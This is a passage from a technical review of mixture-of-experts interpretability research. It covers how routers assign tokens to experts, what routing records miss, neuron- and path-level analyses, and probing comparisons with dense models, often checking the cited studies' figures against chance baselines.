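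Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that specialize in kinds of reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on R1's activations while the model worked through a simulated laboratory task, then listed the experts that ran when a given feature was active. For the feature most associated with "hypothesis", the same five experts were listed for words as varied as "giving", "priority" and "analyzing". But two of the five, experts 15 and 89, were also listed for features associated with "work", "consider" and "so". These two may simply run often on this kind of text, so the result is weak evidence for experts that specialize in reasoning patterns.

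### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that rank highly whatever the subject. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, and three models: OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer they selected experts as follows:

1. They recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question and averaged them within each domain.
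2. They ranked the experts in each domain by average weight. Any expert outside the top k got rank k + 1.
3. They kept experts that reached the top k in more than 80 percent of domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
4. They dropped any expert that another one beat on both average rank and consistency of rank across domains.

They call the remaining experts a standing committee. It had one to five members per layer, which received 14 to 70.5 percent of the routing weight. The top-k sets of different domains were also very similar. Their average overlap (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either) was about 0.87 in each model. Two sets of eight with seven experts in common would score 7/9, or 0.78, so on average fewer than one expert in eight differed.

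The routing weight figures are more notable for showing that the router keeps selecting the same experts than for how much weight those experts receive relative to the others selected. The 70.5 percent figure comes from a DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer with four committee members. The model selects six routed experts per token, so if those four were always among them, they would receive 67 percent of the weight even if it were divided equally.

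The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a model distributes routing weight among its experts. It is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when one expert gets everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues report 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek and 0.95 for Qwen3, and conclude that a few experts dominate more as the pool of experts grows. But if the same k of N experts always shared the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models. Qwen3's higher value therefore mostly reflects its sparser routing.

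The selection rule also helps keep committees small. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert ranked first in all nine domains, so it was the committee's only member. In an early DeepSeek layer, the same six experts ranked in the top six in every domain, but only four were selected for the committee.

A more serious limitation is that the main experiment measures routing only at the last token. At the end of a multiple-choice question, a model has to produce an answer letter, which is much the same task in chemistry as in law. High overlap at that position is therefore little evidence about which experts processed the chemical or legal terms earlier in the question.

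To check whether the format mattered, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which they combined into four groups. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12 to 66 percent of the weight. But the members were often different, and in six of the fourteen layers they list, the web and MMLU committees had no expert in common.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that in OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. They suggest that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, and that other experts supply specialized knowledge. This fits the vocabulary patterns in OpenMoE and OLMoE. When they blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time, the share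 of correct answers fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent for the layers they highlight. They did not block experts outside the committee that were used as much for comparison, so the drop does not show that committee members have a special role.

### The same question, different experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether their result about similar tokens holds for whole passages by comparing 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts in the middle layers of five models. Passages with similar average vectors used experts in similar proportions. Pairs of one web text and one mathematical text tended to have less similar vectors, which would explain why broad domains can use different experts.

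Finer distinctions were harder to find in the records. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 problems from a student mathematics competition and ran the solutions through three MoEs. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of expert use in a layer. They compared these sets only within the same MoE, since expert 5 in one model is unrelated to expert 5 in another.

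When two different models solved the same problem, expert use overlapped by only about 60 percent between their solutions. The overlap was about the same when one model solved two different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. The way a model writes therefore affected expert use about as much as the problem did.

The 60 percent overlap means little by itself, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each held 80 percent of the experts would overlap by about 67 percent, and two that each held half would overlap by 33 percent. The comparison between the conditions is more informative. It is evidence against experts for particular problems or solution methods, but not against experts for broad subjects, because all 30 problems were competition mathematics.

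Routing on a prompt also predicted routing on the answer poorly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned MoE, pairs of related prompts. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, some asked for plain and mathematical explanations of one concept, and some asked for solutions in different languages. The model used nearly the same experts while reading both prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge. Studies that record only short prompts, or only the last token of a question, can miss such differences.

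The most extreme case came from the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. To test how general this was, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, keeping those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. When they did this in up to two layers, prediction loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 percent, but it rose substantially on text that included the model's answers. The removed experts were rarely used during the prompt but became important afterwards.

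Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that gpt-oss begins its answers in a fixed format, so its last layers prepare for the same opening whatever the prompt is about. In line with this, they found less convergence when they removed the chat formatting, and no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B, an instruction-tuned model without the same reasoning format. *DBES* reports the opposite pattern in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, where the experts for different domains become more distinct toward the last layers.

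### Experts with overlapping inputs

Most of these studies sort text by human categories, so they could miss a division of labour that people have no names for. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) avoided such categories in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. They examined three layers in each of six models, including Mixtral, OLMoE and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. For every expert with enough data, they took the vectors of the tokens it received and found the 128 directions along which those vectors varied most.

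They then divided the average distance between experts' sets of directions by the variation among the tokens a single expert handles. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts handle separate parts of the space. The ratios ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, with a median of 0.97, so experts differed from one another about as much as local groups of tokens within one expert did. This counts against the simple picture that each expert has its own region.

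The choice of experts was not arbitrary. Tian and colleagues measured how much of a token's vector lay outside the directions of its selected experts, then did the same for alternative sets of the same size whose experts were used about as often. The portion outside was larger for the alternative sets in all 18 layers, by a median of 28 percent.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the experts selected for a token complement each other, with each covering directions that the others miss. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, they went through each token's experts in order of router score and compared each lower-ranked expert with the best one the router had rejected. In all 39 comparisons, the selected expert covered more of what the higher-ranked experts had missed than the rejected one did. But its lead was always smaller with the actual higher-ranked experts than with substitutes. The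 router seems to choose experts that each suit the token, so they cover many of the same directions.

Adding the next selected expert improved the model's predictions in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. This is evidence against treating most of the experts as redundant. Two experts can receive similar vectors and compute different things from them, because each has its own weights and a nonlinear function. The analysis covers only the inputs to the experts, and only the 128 main directions of those inputs, so it could also miss specialization along weaker directions.

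### How training choices change the record

Load balancing has the best-documented effect on expert specialization. Qiu and colleagues found domain preferences among experts when load was balanced across the global batch, but almost none when it was balanced within micro-batches, where no expert received more than 15 percent of the tokens from code, mathematics or literature. They also tested an alternative method that adjusts a bias on each expert's score. With this method too, the model predicted text better when balancing used the whole batch, with perplexity falling from 8.52 to 8.08, so switching to bias adjustment does not by itself remove the drawbacks of small batches.

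Training without load balancing does not produce specialists either. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried it, the model's first layer initially sent every token to one expert. It later began to use a second, but the others still received almost no tokens.

The usual explanation for Mixtral's even routing is upcycling, in which engineers copy the feed-forward layer of a trained dense model once for each expert, add a new router and continue training. The experts start out identical, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that this limits how far they can diverge. Xue and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that DeepSeek-MoE, which was trained from scratch, has the same token-based routing as OpenMoE, while Mixtral does not. Both explanations rely on reports that Mistral AI used upcycling, and Mixtral's small number of experts could also contribute. Muennighoff and colleagues compared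 the performance, but not the routing, of an upcycled model and one trained from scratch, and found that the model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens.

Experts can also start as copies of different models, as in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), which combined dense models already trained on separate domains. The code expert dominated on programming problems when load balancing was used, but without balancing the router stopped using that expert and favoured the mathematics expert across domains. Routing also did not always match the experts' training. For example, grade-school mathematics problems went mainly to the code expert and a general one.

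Shared experts are meant to handle common work so that the routed experts can specialize. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, but its routed experts overlapped across domains as much as those of OLMoE and Qwen3, which have none. This suggests that the benefit is limited, although the three models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. Muennighoff and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models and found that the one with a shared expert performed slightly worse, but they did not report the effect on specialization.

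Routing patterns tend to form early in training. After 1 percent of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60 percent of the experts selected for a token already matched the finished model's selections, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. OpenMoE's token preferences also stayed almost unchanged when Xue and colleagues cut the share of code in its training data from 52 to 20 percent.

Developers can also train for specialization directly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) found no clear match between tasks and experts under ordinary training, with or without load balancing. Adding a penalty that ties each task to an expert produced a clear match at similar accuracy, but developers must define the tasks in advance, which is difficult for general text. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, instead changed the router to score each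 token relative to a running average of the layer's activations, which reduces the influence of what all tokens share. Routing then followed linguistic structure more closely, and average accuracy on nine reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

### What a routing record leaves out

A routing record shows which expert processed a token, but not what the expert computed. If an expert receives every arXiv token, the record looks the same whether the expert computes something specific to science, does something unrelated for every token, such as tracking punctuation, or adds almost nothing to the residual stream for most of them.

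Routing records also don't show which experts would have been most useful. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, compared the routes that four MoEs took with alternatives that used the same amount of computation. The router's choices agreed well with how useful the routes were on tokens the models predicted confidently, but not on uncertain tokens in difficult reasoning, where better routes consistently existed. Yoon and colleagues point out that training evaluates only the route a token takes, so the router gets no direct information about the others. A researcher who infers an expert's abilities from the tokens routed to it could therefore be misled on the problems where the model struggles.

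Two domains can also share an expert without sharing much of its computation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the neurons that contributed most in one domain were largely different from those in another, even inside experts that both domains used. Some experts that appear to be generalists in routing records may therefore contain specialized parts.

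## Smaller and larger units than the expert: features, neurons and paths

Routing records are counts of tokens per expert, so they can only show structure that follows expert boundaries. Three studies from 2026 looked for structure elsewhere. Lasy and colleagues explained routing by the features in a token's vector. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared individual neurons inside the experts. Ye and colleagues followed tokens through several layers at once. Each study found structure that the counts miss, but the number of things a person would have to describe differs greatly between the studies.

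### Predicting routing from features

Lasy and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders (SAEs) especially suitable for explaining routing, because the router is linear and SAE features are directions that a linear map can detect. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing SAEs with 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active per token. For OLMoE-1B-7B, they trained smaller SAEs with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active per token.

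They then fitted one logistic regression per expert, which turns a weighted sum of feature strengths into a probability that the router selects that expert. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that were correct) and recall (the share of actual selections that the method predicted) and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, predicting from SAE features gave an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 from the token alone and 0.36 from the token and the one before it. A regression on the 128 largest raw entries of the vector reached 0.59, so the learned dictionary helped beyond giving access to the vector. The advantage was smaller in OLMoE, where SAE features scored 0.74, the token alone 0.56, and the best alternative 0.68.

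Routing also depended on many features at once. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 was 0.79 with all 128 active features, 0.62 with eight and 0.28 with one.

The predictions were less accurate where the SAE captured less of the variation in the vectors. In layer 16, it left 19 percent unexplained, the most of the five layers studied, and F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for predictions from the raw entries. The SAEs also took the vector from before the layer's attention part, while the router receives it afterwards, so perfect prediction was probably impossible.

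### How mixed an expert's features are

Lasy and colleagues looked for the features that favour a particular expert by calculating the expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be among the top k. If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k is 2, the second expert has a margin of 0.9 and the third has −0.9. A feature supports an expert if removing it would lower the expert's margin. The researchers ranked features by how much more they supported an expert on tokens the router sent to that expert than on other tokens, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

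They took the 20 highest-ranked features of each expert, asked a language model to describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert covered a single domain, they reasoned, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. On average, the features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty features placed at random in 50 equal clusters would occupy

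50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related, but they cover many topics. This fits the theoretical argument that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference.

Both reference points exaggerate the contrast, though. Each expert in these models receives about an eighth of all tokens, so even a router that kept each cluster's tokens together would give each expert about six of the 50 clusters on average. Those clusters might be closely related, such as anatomy and diseases, but the measure would still count them separately. The figure of 16.6 is also too high if the clusters differ in size, because random features would then fall into the large ones more often. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a better estimate of chance.

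For example, one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b had features for bruises and other injuries, programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Labeling it "medicine" would be misleading, even though injuries are among the topics that cause tokens to be routed to it.

### Writing a description for each expert

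RouterInterp, the method Lasy and colleagues built on these results, uses up to 45 features per expert. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router doesn't select the expert. Claude Sonnet 5 turns these passages into one description of the expert. GPT-5.6 Luna then uses the description to judge 100 new passages per expert, 15 of which contain highlighted tokens that the router sent to that expert.

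| Basis of the explanation | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has the largest effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, the score was 0.42 when the first model saw ordinary passages that the router sent to the expert, not grouped by feature. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the features, and some of the rest comes from having a language model write the description.

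The middle row uses the method of Herbst and colleagues, who reported scores above 0.8 for most experts in their test. Those scores are not comparable with the ones in the middle row. Half of the passages in their test were positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67, and their scoring model accepted looser matches.

A score of 0.49 still means many errors. RouterInterp's precision on gpt-oss-20b was about 0.47 and its recall 0.64. With 15 positive passages out of 100, it would find about ten of them and wrongly flag about eleven others. The scoring model seems reasonably reliable. On 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86 percent of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent.

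The gains in score shrink as the descriptions get longer. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to each description and raised the score by about 0.03. The descriptions cover only why the router selects an expert, not what the expert does to the tokens it receives. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether an expert's topics have something in common, such as needing similar processing.

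### Different neurons in the same expert

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts, at the neurons that contribute most once tokens arrive. They define a neuron's importance for a domain as

I = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖

where a is the neuron's activity, p is the router's weight for its expert, w is the neuron's output direction, and the sum runs over all tokens in a sample of text from that domain. Suppose w has length 2 and the router sends two tokens to the neuron's expert, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. If the neuron's activity is 0.6 on one token and 1.6 on the other, the products are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5, and the importance is 1. Tokens that the router sends elsewhere add nothing.

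They applied this score to six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, using nine groups of text: one of code, and two each for chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese (ordinary text and multiple-choice questions). For each group, they selected the top-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer, or 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, depending on the model, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different groups and about 6 percent for random selections.

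Routing alone could produce part of this pattern, because if medical texts keep going to the same experts, their important neurons will be in those experts. To check, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed and calculated how much two samples would overlap if the neurons within each expert were chosen at random. For Qwen3, the expected overlap was 38 percent, but the overlap between samples from the same group was 66 percent.

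They also calculated how much the groups would overlap if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for all text. For Qwen3, the calculated overlap was 29 percent, but the actual overlap was 16 percent. Domains that share an expert therefore tend to rely on different neurons within it.

### Why domains and tokens both seem to matter

Experts are not evenly divided among the domains either. Using only neurons selected for a single group of text, Zhou and colleagues compared each group's share of these neurons in an expert with its share in the whole layer. If code accounts for 10 percent of such neurons in the layer but 30 percent in one expert, that expert has three times as many code neurons as expected. They call an expert enriched for a domain if the excess is statistically significant.

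On average, 13 to 23 percent of experts were enriched for a given domain, and these held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons selected for that domain alone. On new text, the router also sent enriched experts a larger share of their own domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but only 4 in the older Qwen1.5. This explains how studies can find experts with a preference for code or medicine even though few experts handle only one domain.

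Differences in which tokens appear in each domain explain another part of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample, which made up 9 to 16 percent of the text. In OLMoE, the overlap between domains doubled from 24 to 48 percent, so much of the difference between domains came from their different vocabularies. But the overlap within domains also rose, from 74 to 86 percent. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap therefore shrank by only about a quarter in OLMoE, and by less in the other models. This means the models use partly different neurons for the same common token in a medical text and in a program.

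The domains here depend partly on format. Ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35 percent of their selected neurons, averaged over several selection sizes, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the models depend on these neurons by ablating the top 10 percent for one domain in every layer. Without the neurons selected for code, none of the six models solved more than 0.4 percent of the problems on two programming tests. Before the ablation, Qwen3 had solved 87 and 88 percent. Removing 10 percent of neurons at random lowered scores on the tasks tested by at most 16 points.

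This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for code, but weaker evidence that they are specific to it. Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. They also did not exclude neurons that were important for other domains, which made up 60 to 72 percent of the smaller sets used for the overlap comparison. To show that the code neurons are specific to code, one would have to remove them and find that answers to medical questions stayed mostly intact.

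### How the neurons change during training

The separation between domains appears early in training. Zhou and colleagues found an overlap of 71 percent within domains and 21 percent between them at the first checkpoint they examined, 20 billion tokens into OLMoE's pretraining. The gap stayed between 48 and 52 points through the rest of training.

The neurons that make up each domain's set nevertheless keep changing. Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, the importance rankings of OLMoE's neurons had a median correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for whole experts. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average correlation was 0.34 for neurons and 0.43 for experts. Neuron rankings could change while routing hardly did. Of 240 cases selected for this pattern, 209 showed it again on a separate sample of text, where at most 5 percent of tokens moved to other experts but the correlation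 between neuron rankings fell below 0.90.

Later training changes much less. The largest shift after pretraining came with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, when the median correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open MoE model. It stayed above 0.99 in later stages. A catalogue of important neurons made for a base model might therefore need checking after supervised fine-tuning, but would probably remain valid through later preference training. Stable routing alone does not show that such a catalogue is still valid.

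### The part of the vector that affects the router

Because a router ignores most directions of a token's vector, Ye and colleagues could split the vector into two parts at right angles:

x = x_visible + x_blind, with R·x_blind = 0

R is the router's matrix, so changing x_blind cannot change the scores. For example, suppose the vector is (5, 2, 7), one expert's score is the first entry, and another's is the sum of the first two. The visible part is (5, 2, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 7). The selected expert still processes all three numbers.

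The visible part is small, with at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Within the full vector, a few large entries provide much of the information. A simple classifier using only the largest 2 percent of entries predicted the top-ranked expert with roughly 30 to 80 percent accuracy across six models, compared with at most about 6 percent when it used a random 2 percent.

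Ye and colleagues also found that the visible part changes from layer to layer, which they call rotation. The visible part at a given layer predicted that layer's top-ranked expert with about 99 percent accuracy, as expected, since it determines the scores. But it predicted the next layer's top-ranked expert only about 35 percent of the time, while the blind part did so 65 to 75 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts use the blind part to prepare information for the next router.

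The difference in size explains some of this more simply. Each layer's router matrix responds to its own small set of directions. The current layer's blind part contains nearly all the dimensions, so most of what the next router responds to will usually lie there. The experiment shows that successive routers sort tokens by different properties, but not that experts actively prepare the next router's input.

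The two parts also carry different information. In all six models, the blind part held most of the information about language, token identity and position in the text, especially in the middle layers. The visible part held more of this information near the first and last layers. This is one reason sorting tokens by language or spelling explains middle-layer routing poorly.

### One colon, three paths

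If successive routers sort tokens by different properties, a sequence of experts can be more specific than any single expert in it. Ye and colleagues show this in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 500 examples of the colon. In some, the colon introduces the type of a Python variable, as in "a: int". In others, it introduces a list or explanation, as in "the following information:", or separates hours from minutes, as in "09:30".

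All three colons start with the same token vector. Attention then adds information from the surrounding text, which can change the router's scores. Suppose one layer sends the Python and time colons to expert 3 and the introductory colon to expert 7. The next layer sends the Python and introductory colons to expert 5 and the time colon to expert 9. Experts 3 and 5 each receive two kinds of colon, so neither identifies a single use. But each use has its own path, 3–5 for Python, 7–5 for introductions and 3–9 for times. These expert numbers are invented, but the plotted paths through the model's 48 layers form visibly different bundles for the three uses.

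*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an extreme example of context changing routing, in a model with 1,024 experts per layer. At the three steps measured, only 14 to 33 percent of the experts used for the word "bank" were the same in a sentence about a river and one about finance, and these shared experts mostly handled function words.

To see whether paths also group different words, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b. They recorded each token's top-ranked expert in each layer from 8 to 16 and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea, 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese word for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. Ye and colleagues describe these as typical of thousands of similar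 groups.

They also tested whether the visible part is responsible. In each layer they sorted the visible parts of the vectors into 32 clusters, then grouped tokens that were in the same clusters in all nine layers. They did the same with the blind parts and with the full vectors. Samples of ten tokens per group contained on average 4.3 different tokens when the groups were based on the visible parts, 1.4 when they were based on the full vectors and 1.1 when they were based on the blind parts. Groups based on the blind part mostly contained the same word, while groups based on the visible part contained different words with a similar role.

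At least 95 percent of the groups passed an automated check for interpretability, whichever part of the vector they came from, so groups with a single meaning are not unique to routing. Nine successive divisions into 32 clusters produce very small groups, and small groups of similar vectors are usually easy to describe. The better evidence for paths is that they group words across languages. But that evidence consists of examples and of clusters that imitate paths, and it doesn't include a score for how well a description of a path predicts which new tokens will follow it.

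### How many paths a model uses

Nine layers of 32 experts allow

32⁹ = 35,184,372,088,832

paths, or about 35 trillion. Only the top-ranked expert counts here, although gpt-oss-20b runs four per layer. Ten million tokens can follow at most one in 3.5 million of these paths. Ye and colleagues do not report how many different paths appeared, or what share of tokens belonged to groups large enough to describe.

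Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, counted the paths in a much smaller model, with 24 layers of 16 experts, and found that 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths. At least 5.3 million tokens, nearly three-quarters of the sample, must therefore have followed a path that no other token shared, because with fewer single-token paths the total would exceed 7.18 million.

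Gu and colleagues stress that tokens use only a small fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, but a sample of 7 million tokens can use at most 7 million of them. They also found that recurring paths often have recognizable roles, such as handling punctuation, people's names, verbs like "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. Common paths may be easy to label even if most tokens follow rare ones.

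Sharing router weights within blocks of four layers reduced the number of paths only to 5.1 million. However, a model trained this way lost little accuracy when the researchers restricted its tokens to a few hundred paths.

Shorter paths recur more often. In gpt-oss-20b, there are 1,024 possible paths through two layers and about a million through four. But the shorter the path, the more unrelated tokens share it, and a path through one layer is just an expert. It is an open question whether some intermediate length gives paths that are few enough to list and specific enough to describe. Grouping similar paths might also help, but it would again require deciding which differences matter.

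### Where the three accounts agree

All three studies found that routing carries information about meaning. Features in the token's vector predict routing far better than the token alone, enriched experts attract tokens from their own domain, and some paths group translations together. The studies also found that most experts do several unrelated or loosely related things. All three include OLMoE, but the path groups come only from gpt-oss-20b.

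Ye and colleagues found little information about language in the part of a token's vector that middle-layer routers respond to, while Zhou and colleagues found distinct sets of neurons for Chinese text. These findings can both be true, because an expert processes the whole vector, including the part that does not affect the router. A router could send "overseas" and 海外 to the same expert for their shared meaning, where different neurons could respond to each word. Neither study tested this possibility directly, and it would not explain why some experts receive more Chinese text than others.

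Herbst and colleagues defend the expert as a unit based on its outputs. They found that experts in OLMoE's late layers increasingly raise the probability of narrow sets of tokens. Lasy and colleagues found 10.8 clusters of input features per expert in the last layer of the same model. An expert could fit both descriptions if tokens from many topics reach it for the same reason, such as that a closing bracket should come next. Labeling the expert by its inputs would then make its function look more mixed than it is.

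The choice of unit makes an enormous difference to the work of describing a model. For gpt-oss-20b, with 24 layers, 32 experts per layer and 2,880 neurons per expert, the numbers are:

| Unit | Number in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|
| Experts | 768 |
| Features, at 45 per expert | 34,560 |
| Neurons inside experts | About 2.2 million |
| Possible paths through nine layers | About 35 trillion |

RouterInterp keeps the number of descriptions at 768 by making each one a list. A person can manage that many, but they explain only routing, and only part of it. The neuron analysis adds detail but does not show what each neuron means. The 6.25 percent of neurons identified for a domain in Qwen3 still comes to about 295,000 across 48 layers, and a neuron that is important for medical text does not necessarily represent a medical concept.

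Explaining a single token takes far fewer units. In gpt-oss-20b, a token passes through 96 experts, so 96 descriptions would cover its routing. A single description of a path could replace the expert descriptions for nine layers, but only if enough other tokens had followed that path for someone to work out what it means.

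## Comparing neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models

We need direct comparisons to tell whether MoE models are easier to interpret than dense models, because knowing how MoE models divide their work is not enough. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons. Herbst and colleagues probed neurons in existing models and found that those inside experts matched single concepts better than dense neurons did. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues trained dense and MoE models on the same data and found that the output of the MoE layers was harder to describe.

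### How k-sparse probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2023) that restricts the classifier to k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the layer has something close to a dedicated neuron for the concept, whereas a probe that needs thirty indicates that the layer spreads the concept over many neurons.

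To choose the neurons, the researcher calculates for each neuron j

dⱼ = |average of hⱼ with the concept − average of hⱼ without it|

and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Suppose the concept is "this token is a digit" and a layer has three neurons:

| Neuron | Average activity on digits | Average activity on other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
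| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With k = 1 the probe uses neuron A, and with k = 2 it uses A and C. A logistic regression then learns to predict yes or no from the activity of the selected neurons.

Suppose the researcher tests the one-neuron probe on 100 digits and 100 other tokens. If it flags 90 of the digits and 10 of the others, precision and recall are both 0.90, and so is F1. If neuron A also responds to French words, the probe might flag 60 of the other tokens instead of 10. Precision then drops to 0.60 and F1 to 0.72. Adding a second neuron that responds only to French would let the probe avoid those mistakes. Polysemantic neurons therefore tend to produce a low score at k = 1 that rises as k grows.

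A high score at k = 1 does not prove that a neuron is monosemantic, however. A neuron can score well by separating the concept from the other tokens in the sample, even if it also responds to something rare in the sample.

### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE and six dense models. They paired each MoE with a dense model that has a similar number of active parameters, choosing one from the same family where they could.

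| MoE model | Routed experts active per token | Routed experts in the whole model | Dense partner | Layers in the dense partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | Pythia-12B | 36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 768 | Ministral-3-3B | 26 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 64 | About 1,800 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 64 | About 3,000 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
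| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |

The twelfth model, the dense OLMo-7B, served for an extra comparison with OLMoE.

Of the 58 concepts, 16 are parts of speech, 12 are elements of LaTeX such as superscripts and denominators, and 20 are programming constructs such as loops and comments. The other 10 describe the characters in a token, for example whether it contains a digit or starts with a capital letter. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They fitted probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

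They probed each layer in dense models and each expert in MoE models, using only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. For every concept and every k from 1 to 64, they reported the score of the model's best layer or expert.

Experts scored higher than dense models in all the pairs. With a single neuron (k = 1), the experts' average scores were often close to the maximum, while dense models scored lower and caught up as k increased. Nearly every concept in all four categories had a higher score in the MoE than in its dense partner. Scores also varied less between concepts in the MoE models, whereas dense models represented some concepts poorly in every test the researchers ran. The differences are moderate in absolute terms, since the average scores in the plots range from about 0.8 to 1.

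The MoE models have more total parameters than the dense models they were paired with, which alone could have raised their scores. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about as many total parameters and uses roughly seven times as many per token. OLMoE still scored higher.

The scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, had the lowest scores of the MoE models, though they were still higher than its dense partner's. Models that run about 6 percent of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the highest. The toy models of superposition predicted this trend. Herbst and colleagues conclude in a plain-language summary that the industry's move to sparser routing "is making AI more transparent by design".

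In their April 2026 preprint, Herbst and colleagues described polysemanticity as "a direct function" of routing sparsity. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, they called the relationship systematic and the two properties closely associated. The softer wording is justified because the experiment's design could produce some of the same results even if expert neurons were no less polysemantic than neurons in dense models.

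### Choosing the best of many experts

For each concept, OLMo-7B's score is the best of 32 layers, while OLMoE's is the best of 1,024 experts. The paper does not describe using separate tokens to choose the best layer or expert. If the researchers chose by score on the test tokens, they would have favoured experts that scored well on those tokens by chance.

Experts are also tested on fewer tokens. A dense layer processes all 1,250 test tokens for a concept, while the average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of them (about 156) and the average Qwen3 expert receives a sixteenth (about 78). Scores from smaller tests are less reliable because chance affects them more.

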